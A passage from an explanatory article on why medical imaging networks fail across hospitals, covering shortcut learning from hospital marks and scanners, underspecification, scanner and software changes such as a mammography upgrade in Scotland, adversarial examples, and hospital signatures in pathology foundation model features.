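Networks also learn easy patterns sooner. A metal letter "L" looks almost the same on every film, while pneumonia varies in place, size and density. Under the usual measure of error, the correction that a patient's film causes is proportional to the gap between the predicted risk and the outcome. If a sick patient has a predicted risk of 50%, the correction is 0.5. Once the network has used the letter to raise that risk to 90%, the correction is only 0.1, so the network learns much less from that film about what the lung looks like.

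### When a mark beats the lung

Suppose a developer pools 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals, one per patient. Hospital A is a referral centre where 900 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B only 100 do. Each hospital prints its own mark on its X-rays. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with pneumonia have a visible shadow on the lung, as do 20% of patients without it. A network that uses only the mark is right for 90% of patients, compared with 80% for one that uses only the lung.

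Reading both the mark and the lung does not make the yes-or-no answer more accurate than reading the mark alone. At hospital A, 180 sick patients and 80 healthy ones have clear lungs, so a patient there with a clear lung still has a 69% chance of pneumonia. At hospital B, a patient with a shadow on the lung has only a 31% chance of pneumonia. The most accurate answer therefore depends only on the mark, and the lung affects only how patients rank within each hospital.

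Suppose the mix reverses, so that 100 patients are sick at A and 900 at B. The lungs look the same as before, but the mark indicates the correct diagnosis for only 10% of patients. The last column below shows the AUROC of a network that combines the lung and the mark in the way that worked best on the training data.

| Share sick at A and B | Accuracy from the lung | Accuracy from the mark | AUROC using both |
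|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% (training) | 80% | 90% | 0.95 |
| 50% and 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.65 |
| 10% and 90% | 80% | 10% | 0.15 |

Within either hospital, the same network has an AUROC of 0.80 in every row, because all the patients there have the same mark. The 0.95 comes from comparing patients at A with patients at B.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Real data can be almost as lopsided. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that extracted labels from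 Mount Sinai's reports also counted cases where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

The researchers rebuilt CheXNet, the chest X-ray network from the first section, and trained it on each large dataset and on both together. These are the AUROCs on held-out patients.

| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
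| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network's score of 0.931 comes mostly from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the image, scores 0.861 on the same pooled test. Within each hospital, the network trained on both datasets did about as well as one trained only on that hospital's data.

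The pooled network's fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is a misleading measure of how badly it transferred, because the internal score of 0.931 overstated its accuracy within any single hospital. The pooled network did better in Indiana than either of the others, although with only 39 pneumonia cases there, that advantage could be chance.

A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were a strong clue, but cropping them out would not have removed every clue. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 regions per image each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The clues clearly extend beyond one corner of the image, although the regions aren't independent, because a value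 in a network's last layers draws on a wide area of the image.

The researchers tested whether a difference in prevalence causes a network to use these clues. They drew groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC was 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 on the pooled test and 0.683 in Indiana. The Indiana confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence that the imbalance raised the pooled AUROC is stronger than the evidence that it lowered the Indiana AUROC.

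Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency films with no errors in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used portable machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency films with black and white inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked at the images afterwards.

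### Hip fractures after matching

A network that can recognise the scanner doesn't necessarily rely on it to make diagnoses. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) measured this reliance using 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. The network detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. From the same image features, it could identify the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00 and predict whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUROC of 0.79.

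They then compared the 207 test images that showed a fracture with images that didn't, choosing the second group to match the first more and more closely in everything except the fracture.

| How the researchers chose the images without a fracture | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, order priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

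The model did no better than guessing at separating the two groups in the last row (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). A model that detected the break itself would still have separated them. The hospital variables alone, without any image, predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89.

The experiment is weaker evidence against deep learning in general than it appears, because the model was unusually crude. Badgeley and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs, kept its features fixed, and compressed them to ten numbers per X-ray before fitting a logistic regression. The compression keeps whatever varies most between images, which was mainly the scanner. The images were only 299 pixels wide, so a thin fracture line may have been lost before the fitting began. The training data also contained just 572 fracture images.

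The same researchers applied the matching to a network that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, and its AUROC was 0.99 before and after matching. That network first cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 pixels. It also had about twice as many training images, with a fracture rate of 12%. The test was less strict because the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, but the result is good evidence that a network need not depend on shortcuts when it has enough cases and the disease is clearly visible in the images.

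### COVID-19 films and surgical ink

Early in the pandemic, many developers collected their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and their other X-rays from another, so the source perfectly predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this worst-case confounding. In an interview with the Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, Janizek said that it allows a system "to just learn to recognize datasets".

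They reproduced the practice with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their performance on images from Valencia in Spain. Simpler networks lost as much, so network size was not the cause. The loss remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in labelling is a less likely explanation.

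DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative film. This raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about a million-fold for the negative film and lowered them by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 random swaps of the same size, at most four had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative film to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive films, raised the odds about 700-fold. These results come from individual films, so they are better evidence of the mechanism than of its average size.

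Collecting both groups in the same region did not solve the problem. When the researchers trained networks only on the Valencian images, the networks again did well on test images from the same dataset and poorly on the first dataset. The negative films came from one hospital and an earlier period, and the positive films from several hospitals. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later looked for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative films. It found them in COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Careful collection can therefore remove some shortcuts, although the study's detectors could find only the kinds they were built to look for.

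An external test may also miss a shortcut that exists at both hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in films from either source, so if COVID-19 is more common among men at both, a network could score well by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. They measured the half that disappeared, but not how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts present at both hospitals.

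Products on the market can have the same weakness. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a network allowed in Europe as a medical device for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer, on three sets of magnified images, each of 130 pigmented lesions. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), surgical ink raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles, causing more false alarms. A plausible reason is that doctors mark lesions they intend to remove, so ink and melanoma often appear together in training images.

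These experiments date from 2018 to 2020, but the problem persists. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, names shortcut learning as a major reason radiology produced so few usable COVID-19 models, and says more data does not necessarily help. It bases this on earlier work rather than a new test.

*DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that combine several kinds of data. A memory clinic may enrol older patients with Alzheimer's disease and younger people without it. Brain scans and memory scores both change with age, so the two can agree because both reflect age. In simulations where the link between age-like background factors and disease reversed, an uncorrected model had an AUROC of 0.043 in one setting and 0.265 in another, meaning it usually rated people without the disease as more likely to have it than people with it.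 The simulations gave the model the underlying variables directly, so this failure can occur without image data.

Zhu and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care across two real databases. Their correction raised the AUROC over ordinary training by about 0.035 in each direction. This gain is consistent with ordinary training still relying on shortcuts, but the researchers call these experiments exploratory, and other parts of their method could have contributed to the gain.

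### Equal test scores, different networks

Sometimes two patterns predict the label equally well in the training data, and training has no basis for preferring either. Researchers call this *underspecification*. A model with only two inputs is enough to produce it. Let s be 1 if the lung has a shadow and m be 1 if the film has a certain mark, and let

log odds of disease = a·s + b·m − 2

Suppose every sick patient in the training data has both the shadow and the mark, and every healthy patient has neither. Then s and m are always equal, so only the sum a + b affects the predictions, and each training step changes a and b by the same amount. The difference between a and b therefore stays at its random initial value.

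One training run might end with a = 3 and b = 1, and another with a = 1 and b = 3. Both models give every sick patient a risk of 88% and every healthy patient a risk of 12%, so no test on similar patients can distinguish them. At a hospital that doesn't use the mark, a patient with a shadow gets a risk of 73% from the first model and 27% from the second.

A real network has far more room for such differences, since the one Zech and colleagues used has 6,963,081 weights. The *random seed* is a number that determines a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training images. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can reach the same internal score with different mixtures of features. DeGrave's team warns in Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that this randomness can produce "a whole range of models".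 The team audited hundreds of networks to cover that range, but these also differed in small design choices, so the variation among them can't be attributed to the seed alone.

Because of underspecification, if a company retrains its network, an earlier validation result from another hospital may no longer apply, even if the training data and internal score are the same.

### Patients hidden in the average

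A diagnosis can cover groups of patients whose X-rays look quite different. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube into the chest. Zech and colleagues note that many of the NIH X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show such a tube, which is much easier to see than a thin rim of air around the lung.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 test films with a pneumothorax show a chest tube, and a network detects the pneumothorax in 95% of these but in only half of the other 200. Its overall sensitivity is 86%, an average over the two groups. In an emergency department, where patients arrive without a tube, its sensitivity is 50%, even though it reads each kind of film as well as it did in the test. The patients who most need the diagnosis were in the smaller group. Because the label doesn't distinguish the two groups, nobody would see the problem without going back to the images.

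A different mix of subgroups can also raise a score. Lasko and colleagues point out that a developer could make a model look much better by filling the test set with easy cases. For example, if a network has an AUROC of 0.70 when the healthy patients are 100 people who are hard to classify, adding 900 healthy patients who all score lower than any sick patient raises the AUROC to 0.97. A model may score higher at an outside hospital for the same reason.

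### Is it cheating?

Lasko and colleagues object to describing shortcuts as a kind of cheating, as some researchers do. They argue that blaming the model is unproductive because the training data consist of inputs and labels, and these do not show which patterns the developers had in mind. Clinicians use context too. Pathologists want to know where on the body a biopsy came from, and Badgeley and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians interpret images better when they know the patient's circumstances. Lasko and colleagues also warn that removing every pattern that varies between hospitals could ruin a model's accuracy, although they did not measure this.

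This is a fair reply, but a hospital still has to decide whether it wants a network to use such context. That depends first on how long the clue will stay linked to the disease. Patients too ill to leave their beds need portable films at any hospital, so a portable film is likely to indicate serious illness in many places. A scanner's brand is informative only while the hospital keeps sending the same kinds of patients to that machine. If Mount Sinai had moved an emergency scanner to an inpatient ward, a network that relied on the appearance of its images would have changed its predictions even though the patients were the same. In the two-hospital example, following the mark is better than reading the lung only while more than 80% of patients at A, and fewer than 20% at B, are sick.

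A clue that predicts a disease at every hospital can be useless if it appears only after diagnosis. A chest tube, for example, is a good sign of pneumothorax at any hospital, but only because a doctor has already found the pneumothorax. Zech and colleagues warn that a network relying on such clues could pass external tests and still have little clinical value.

Badgeley and colleagues consider it acceptable for a system that works alone to use context, but risky for one that advises a doctor who has the same information. Suppose a recent fall triples the odds of a hip fracture, raising a patient's risk from 3% to 8.5%, and the network has already picked up the fall from traces in the image. If the doctor assumes the network's prediction is based on the bone alone and triples the odds again for the fall, the estimate becomes 22%.

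Badgeley and colleagues simulated this situation by combining the image model's prediction with the patient's details as if the two were independent. This gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together and 0.79 for the patient's details alone. In this case, the double counting reduced the benefit of adding the image but did not eliminate it.

Clinicians can also change how they interpret a clue. A radiologist who moves to a hospital where everyone gets portable films can learn this on the first day and stop treating them as a sign of serious illness. A network with fixed weights keeps using the old association until someone retrains or corrects it.

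Some context is necessary to interpret the evidence. Zhu and colleagues show this with an invented example in which a measurement is the sum of a disease effect, a background effect such as age, and random noise. A rule that diagnoses from the background alone is wrong for 10% of patients in the training group, and for 90% when enrolment reverses the link between background and disease. A rule that subtracts the background effect from the measurement before diagnosing is wrong for 2.3% in both groups. Both rules use the patient's background, but the second uses it only to work out what a normal measurement would be for that patient. The second rule requires knowing exactly how the background affects the measurement, which the example assumes.

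## Why can a barely visible change to an image alter a network's answer?

A shortcut such as the look of a portable film at least carries some information about the patient. But a network's answer can also change when an image changes for reasons unrelated to the patient, such as a manufacturer adjusting how its machine sharpens pictures. Doctors may not notice the difference.

### Thousands of small changes that add up

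An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 brightness values. For small changes, a network behaves roughly like a regression with one coefficient per pixel:

change in log odds ≈ w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w₅₀₁₇₆δ₅₀₁₇₆

Here δ₁ is the change in the first pixel's brightness, and the weight w₁ is how much the log odds rise when that pixel becomes one grey level brighter.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and every weight is either +0.00009 or −0.00009. A person can't see the difference if each pixel changes by one grey level, up or down. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel out. The typical total grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so it is 224 × 0.00009, or about 0.02, which moves a predicted risk of 10% up or down by about 0.2 percentage points. But if each pixel changes by one level in the direction of its own weight, all the effects add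 up. The total is then 50,176 × 0.00009, or about 4.5, which is 224 times as large and raises the same patient's predicted risk from 10% to 91%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that the effect of an aligned change grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays the same size. At 448 by 448 pixels, an aligned change would have 448 times the effect of a random one.

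A new scanner or stain lies between these cases, because it changes many pixels in a consistent way but isn't designed to fool the network. Suppose a scanner's changes agree with the direction of the weights in 55% of the pixels and oppose it in 45%. The net effect is about 0.45, a tenth of the effect when every pixel agrees, and it raises a 10% risk to 15%. That is 22 times the effect of random noise. The scanner also does this to every patient's image, so testing more patients will not average the error away.

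How closely a change to an image matches the network's weights depends on what the network measures. A filter that detects edges has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. Brightening the whole image evenly doesn't change the filter's output, because the two sides cancel. Sharpening makes the bright side of each edge brighter and the dark side darker, which strengthens the filter's response.

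The linear account has limits. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a small change can flip a linear classifier's answer when the patient's score is close to the threshold relative to the overall size of the weights. Scores aren't always that close, and *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) mentions experiments in which linear classifiers lacked this weakness, although its own experiments support the linear explanation. Deep networks also aren't linear all the way from an original image to one altered to fool them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced a network's output along that path and found the response more non-linear than in a random direction. The sum above therefore shows how tiny changes can accumulate, but it is a poor way to calculate how far a real network's output will move.

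### Stored averages and fine texture

Many convolutional networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which keep the values inside the network on a standard scale. During training, such a layer subtracts each feature's average over the current group of images and divides by its standard deviation. The layer also stores running averages of both numbers, which it uses for every new image after training.

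Suppose a feature had an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on the training scanner, and a new scanner raises all its values by 3. After normalisation, the average is 1.5 instead of 0. The next step in many networks sets every negative value to zero. If the values follow a bell curve, this step removed about half of them on the training scanner but removes only 7% on the new one. The feature used to be active in some parts of an image and is now active almost everywhere. The next layer's stored averages no longer fit either.

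Changes to fine texture can also mislead a network. Suppose the brightness of a patch of tissue alternates between 100 and 110 from one pixel to the next, while a shadow across the same image darkens gradually by 40 grey levels over 100 pixels. If a scanner's software averages each pixel with its neighbour, the alternating pattern becomes a flat 105, but the shadow looks the same. This doesn't affect a radiologist who judges the shadow, but a network that had learned to use the alternating pattern can no longer do so. Noise and sharpening can instead create texture that isn't in the tissue.

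Compression also affects fine detail. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*, a review of how studies document their images, notes that slide scanners save files in proprietary formats, each with its own compression. It adds that many researchers then save pieces of these images again as JPEG files, which discards some detail. The review did not measure how much this reduces accuracy.

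Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, measured how changes to images affect accuracy by altering the test images of 12 public datasets, including X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. They simulated compression, noise, blur, changes in brightness and faults such as air bubbles on a slide, each at five levels of severity. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis.

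| Network | Original images | Altered images | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 |

ResNet50 and DenseNet121, the two networks whose standard designs use batch normalisation throughout, lost the most. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, normalises its values for each image separately. This fits the explanation above, but the networks differ in many other ways, and the study did not include a test that changed only the normalisation. Di Salvo and colleagues note that ResNet50 and DenseNet121 do not rank this low on everyday photographs, and suggest that training set size may matter.

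The results also suggest that fine texture matters. On compressed or pixelated images, ResNet50 made 1.77 times as many errors as AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. On images with faults specific to the type of examination, such as bubbles or black corners, ResNet50 made slightly fewer errors than AlexNet. These averages include severe, obvious alterations, so they overstate the effect of barely visible ones.

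### Tissue slides from five hospitals

Simulated faults may not resemble the differences between real hospitals. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts, includes about 450,000 small images taken from 50 slides in Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals. A model must decide whether the centre of each image contains breast cancer that has spread. Half of the centres do, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

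A DenseNet-121 trained on three of the hospitals averaged 93.2% accuracy on held-out images from those hospitals and 70.3% at a fifth hospital, which the benchmark's developers chose because its slides looked the most different. These averages cover ten training runs with different random seeds, with settings chosen for their accuracy at the fourth hospital. When the developers instead chose the settings by accuracy at the training hospitals, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.1 points at those hospitals and 4.9 points at the fifth. This larger variation at the fifth hospital is an example of underspecification in real data.

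The same kind of network still fails in the same way. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a new run in which it scored 96.6% on held-out images from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% on images from the other two. The run deliberately followed the 2020 method, so it confirms the old finding but doesn't test newer methods.

The benchmark's internal test images are unusually easy because they come from the same 30 slides as the training images, so part of the gap would exist even without differences between hospitals. *PRISM* (2026) notes that each hospital contributed only about ten slides, and that most of the tumour images come from two or three of them. It reports that an attempt to take training and test images from separate slides left one hospital with tumour in 5.8% of its training images and 81% of its test images.

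*WILDS* reports a better comparison, in which the test images stay the same. Moving one of the fifth hospital's slides into the training data raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. The images were therefore readable, and much of the lost accuracy came from their unfamiliar look. *WILDS* cites earlier work that found staining to be the main difference between the hospitals. But according to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), the three training hospitals used the same scanner, while each of the other two used a different one, so this dataset can't cleanly separate the effects of staining and scanner.

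### The same slide on several scanners

Researchers can isolate a scanner's effect by scanning the same glass slides on different machines. *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images* did this with 323 lung cancer specimens and six scanners. The network predicts from the tissue's appearance whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. Predictions from five of the six scanners agreed in 90.4% of cases. In the rest, the answer depended on the scanner. Even on a single scanner, switching between two magnifications changed the answer in 7.1% of cases.

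Other networks are much less sensitive. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, a network that outlines tumours did about equally well on images from five scanners. Its average Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, ranged from 82.9% to 84.6%. The difference may be due to the task, since a tumour's outline is visible at a coarse scale, whereas a network that predicts a mutation probably has to rely on subtler features.

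A model's AUROC can stay similar across scanners even when some patients' scores cross the decision threshold. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* found AUROCs of 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 for a lung cancer model on three scanners. By contrast, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of sarcomas, found that a ResNet50-based classifier became noticeably less accurate when its training and test slides came from different brands of scanner.

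Pathologists seem to cope better with these differences. *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* compares breast cancer slides from three scanners. One gave warm colours and a very dense brown stain, another gave cold colours and a weaker stain, and the third was neutral but had more background noise. According to the study, such differences generally do not hinder pathologists. Each scanner was at a different institution, though, so some of the differences may come from the staining rather than the scanners.

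### A software upgrade in Scotland

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest example from a working health service. The study applied Mia, a commercial system for detecting breast cancer, to the mammograms of 55,916 women screened in north-east Scotland between 2016 and 2019. All five X-ray machines were the same model, and nobody had evaluated Mia on that model before.

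Mia ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but its standard threshold would have recalled 47.7% of them for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled. The manufacturer then calculated a new threshold from local data, but the researchers noticed that the recall rate on individual machines still jumped at a certain date. According to the image files, these jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

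| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Women Mia would recall, by month | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| Women the first human reader recalled, by month | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

Four of the machines received the upgrade, at different times, so a sudden change in the women attending is an unlikely explanation. Mia did not change during the study, and the first human reader's sensitivity and specificity stayed about the same. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, describe the upgrade as a change in sharpness hardly visible to the eye, although they attribute it to a later software version than the original study does.

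To keep the recall rate stable, Mia's threshold had to be 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. If the scores are treated as risks, the difference is about 0.7 in log odds. In the example at the start of this section, changing each pixel by one grey level would cause a shift of this size if the direction of the change matched the sign of the weight in 58% of the pixels. With the two thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women whose data were not used to set them and found 91.4% of the cancers that screening had detected. The first reader recalled 5.4% and found 86.1%.

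Newer systems also show good ranking but unstable thresholds. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues tested Google's mammography system on the records of 115,973 women from five British screening services (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). The system would have recalled 10.9% of women examined on the model of mammography machine used in Scotland, but 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor. These were different women, so the machine may not explain the whole gap.

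The researchers then ran the system silently at 12 sites in London in 2023, with thresholds based on data from around 2016. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, more than the researchers had aimed for. After about two weeks they adjusted the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUROC was 0.98, the same as in the older records. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, an earlier study of another commercial system, reported an AUROC of 0.93 on one manufacturer's machines and 0.92 on another's. At the same threshold, however, the sensitivity was 90.1% on the first and 81.8% on the second.

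Human readers are less affected because manufacturers process mammograms to look good to the human eye, according to Mackenzie and colleagues. AI companies train on these processed images largely because hospitals rarely keep the unprocessed ones, so their systems depend on choices that manufacturers made for people. Direct comparisons support this difference between AI and human readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* reports an experiment in which two commercial systems and 13 expert radiologists read 80 mammograms with simulated blur, noise and contrast faults, some mild enough for radiologists to accept.

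Such differences in equipment are normal. Mackenzie's team collected settings from 498 British mammography machines between January 2023 and February 2024. The machines included seven models, each with two to seven software versions in use. Some machines from one manufacturer used 80% of its standard X-ray dose and others 150%, which changes how noisy the images are. The team did not test any AI system on these images, so the audit does not show how often these differences cause failures.

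### Deliberate changes

The worst case is a change calculated to fool the network. Computer scientists call an image altered in this way an *adversarial example*. Such a change corresponds to the aligned one in the first example, which was invisible but raised a risk from 10% to 91%. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) produced such images for networks that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. These laboratory demonstrations don't show how often anyone would try this in a hospital.

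An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate the most damaging change. Without a copy, the attacker needs either to see how the network scores many images or to have a similar network that the same change fools. In every case, the attacker must be able to alter the image before the network receives it. Someone with that access could often substitute another patient's image instead. A barely visible change is attractive mainly because a doctor who checks the image will see nothing wrong with it.

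People who work in the health system may have a motive to alter scans. A clinic paid per operation could profit if scans appear to justify more operations, and an insurer could profit if they appear to justify fewer. A company testing a drug could want scans to show that patients are improving.

A network that resists attacks may still fail after a change of scanner, even though that change is milder. The two kinds of resistance are related, because both depend on the network's weights. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* describes earlier work in which a classifier trained entirely on adversarial examples still learned to tell the categories apart. The altered images must therefore contain patterns that predict the category but that people don't notice, and a new scanner can change such patterns too.

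But resistance to the worst change doesn't guarantee resistance to a particular one. In the first example, the worst change moved the log odds by 4.5 and the scanner moved them by 0.45. Suppose the worst change moves a second network's log odds by only 1.1. If its remaining weights have the same sign as the scanner's changes in 80% of the pixels, the scanner moves its log odds by about 0.7. The second network is four times as resistant to attack but more sensitive to the new scanner. Training against attacks also usually covers only tiny changes to each pixel, whereas a scanner can make a whole image 20 grey levels darker.

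*MNIST-C* (2019) tested networks on handwritten digits altered in 15 ordinary ways, such as blur, rotation and changed brightness. Existing defences against attacks did not make networks reliable on these images. The researchers had picked changes that networks handle poorly, and digits are much simpler than medical images, so the size of the effect may differ in a hospital.

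## Are large pretrained models and language models less fragile?

A *foundation model* is a large network that developers train once on a broad collection of data and reuse for many tasks. This training, called *pretraining*, usually needs no diagnoses. In one common method for images, the computer takes two crops of the same picture, alters their colours slightly, and adjusts the network until it produces similar numbers for both. After millions of pictures, the network can turn any image into a list of several hundred numbers, called the image's *features*. A hospital or company then freezes the network and fits a small classifier to the features of its own labelled patients. If that classifier is a logistic regression, researchers call it a *linear probe*.

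The hip-fracture model of Badgeley and colleagues was an early, crude version of this approach. They used a network trained on everyday photographs without training it further, and the image features they kept mostly reflected which scanner was used. Newer models learn from far more images, often medical ones.

This should help for two reasons. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* points out that pathology models are trained on tens of thousands of slides from many organs, laboratories and scanners, so differences in stain should affect them less. The classifier is also small. A linear probe that uses 768 features to make a yes-or-no diagnosis has 769 numbers to fit, compared with almost seven million in the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues, so it is less able to memorise quirks of the training patients.

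But two crops of one slide have the same stain as well as the same tissue, so a feature that measures the stain also helps to match them. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) makes the similar point that these pretraining methods capture any differences in the data, including technical ones. Altering the colours during pretraining discourages such features, but it cannot imitate every difference between laboratories.

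Even when the large network is frozen, the classifier trained on its features can reintroduce the shortcut. Suppose one feature indicates tumour and another indicates which scanner was used. If cancer is more common on one scanner in the local training data, the logistic regression gives the scanner feature a weight, just as the pneumonia network came to rely on each hospital's mark.

### Is the hospital still in the features?

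De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models available by January 2025. They used 2,000 small images of tissue from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and calculated a *robustness index*:

index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

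The score is the number of an image's neighbours that have its cancer type divided by the number that come from its medical centre, so 30 and 40 neighbours give a score of 0.75. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of the model it was meant to improve on. A linear probe on Phikon-v2's features identified the cancer type for 83% of images and the centre for 99.3%.

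Two images picked at random from this collection have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of coming from the same centre, so a useless model with random features would score 1 on the index, higher than nine of the ten models. The low scores are worrying only because the models do recognise cancer types and still group images more strongly by centre.

De Jong and colleagues also checked whether this grouping causes mistakes. They classified each image by a vote of its nearest neighbours and looked at the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. With five medical centres, about 20% of these neighbours should come from the same centre as the image by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

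Kömen and colleagues extended the test to 20 models and found weaknesses in all of them. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 on a revised index with a maximum of 1, and they rose with the amount of pretraining data (a correlation of 0.69). Models trained on more data also tend to be larger and newer, so the amount of data may not fully explain the higher scores. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* concludes that data diversity matters more than volume.

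Features that reveal which hospital an image came from do not necessarily ruin a diagnosis, because a classifier can ignore that information. HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reproduces a figure showing that Virchow2's features separate tumour from normal tissue first and medical centres second, although the centre can still be identified for most images. The danger is greater when features separate centres first, and Kömen and colleagues found that the less robust models can cause major diagnostic errors.

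*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem persists in current models but that further training can reduce it. Ten models averaged 0.72 on the revised index, and training them further to ignore scanner and stain raised the average to 0.87. The paper also examined Phikon-v2's features for lymph-node slides from the five Dutch hospitals in the Camelyon collection. Before the extra training, the features grouped by hospital and had no relation to cancer. Afterwards they grouped by cancer, with almost no relation to hospital, even though none of the five hospitals had contributed to that training.

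Filiot and colleagues work for Waiv, the company that released two of the retrained models, and their claim of a 43% gain in performance with no trade-off overstates the results. The 43% is calculated from the models' ranks, and the underlying scores rose much less, for example from 54.9 to 56.6 on a set of 63 slide-level tasks. On one of the benchmarks, five of the ten models became slightly worse calibrated and four became slightly less accurate with a linear probe. Retraining raised the older Phikon model's score on the Dutch slides from 0.01 to only 0.24.

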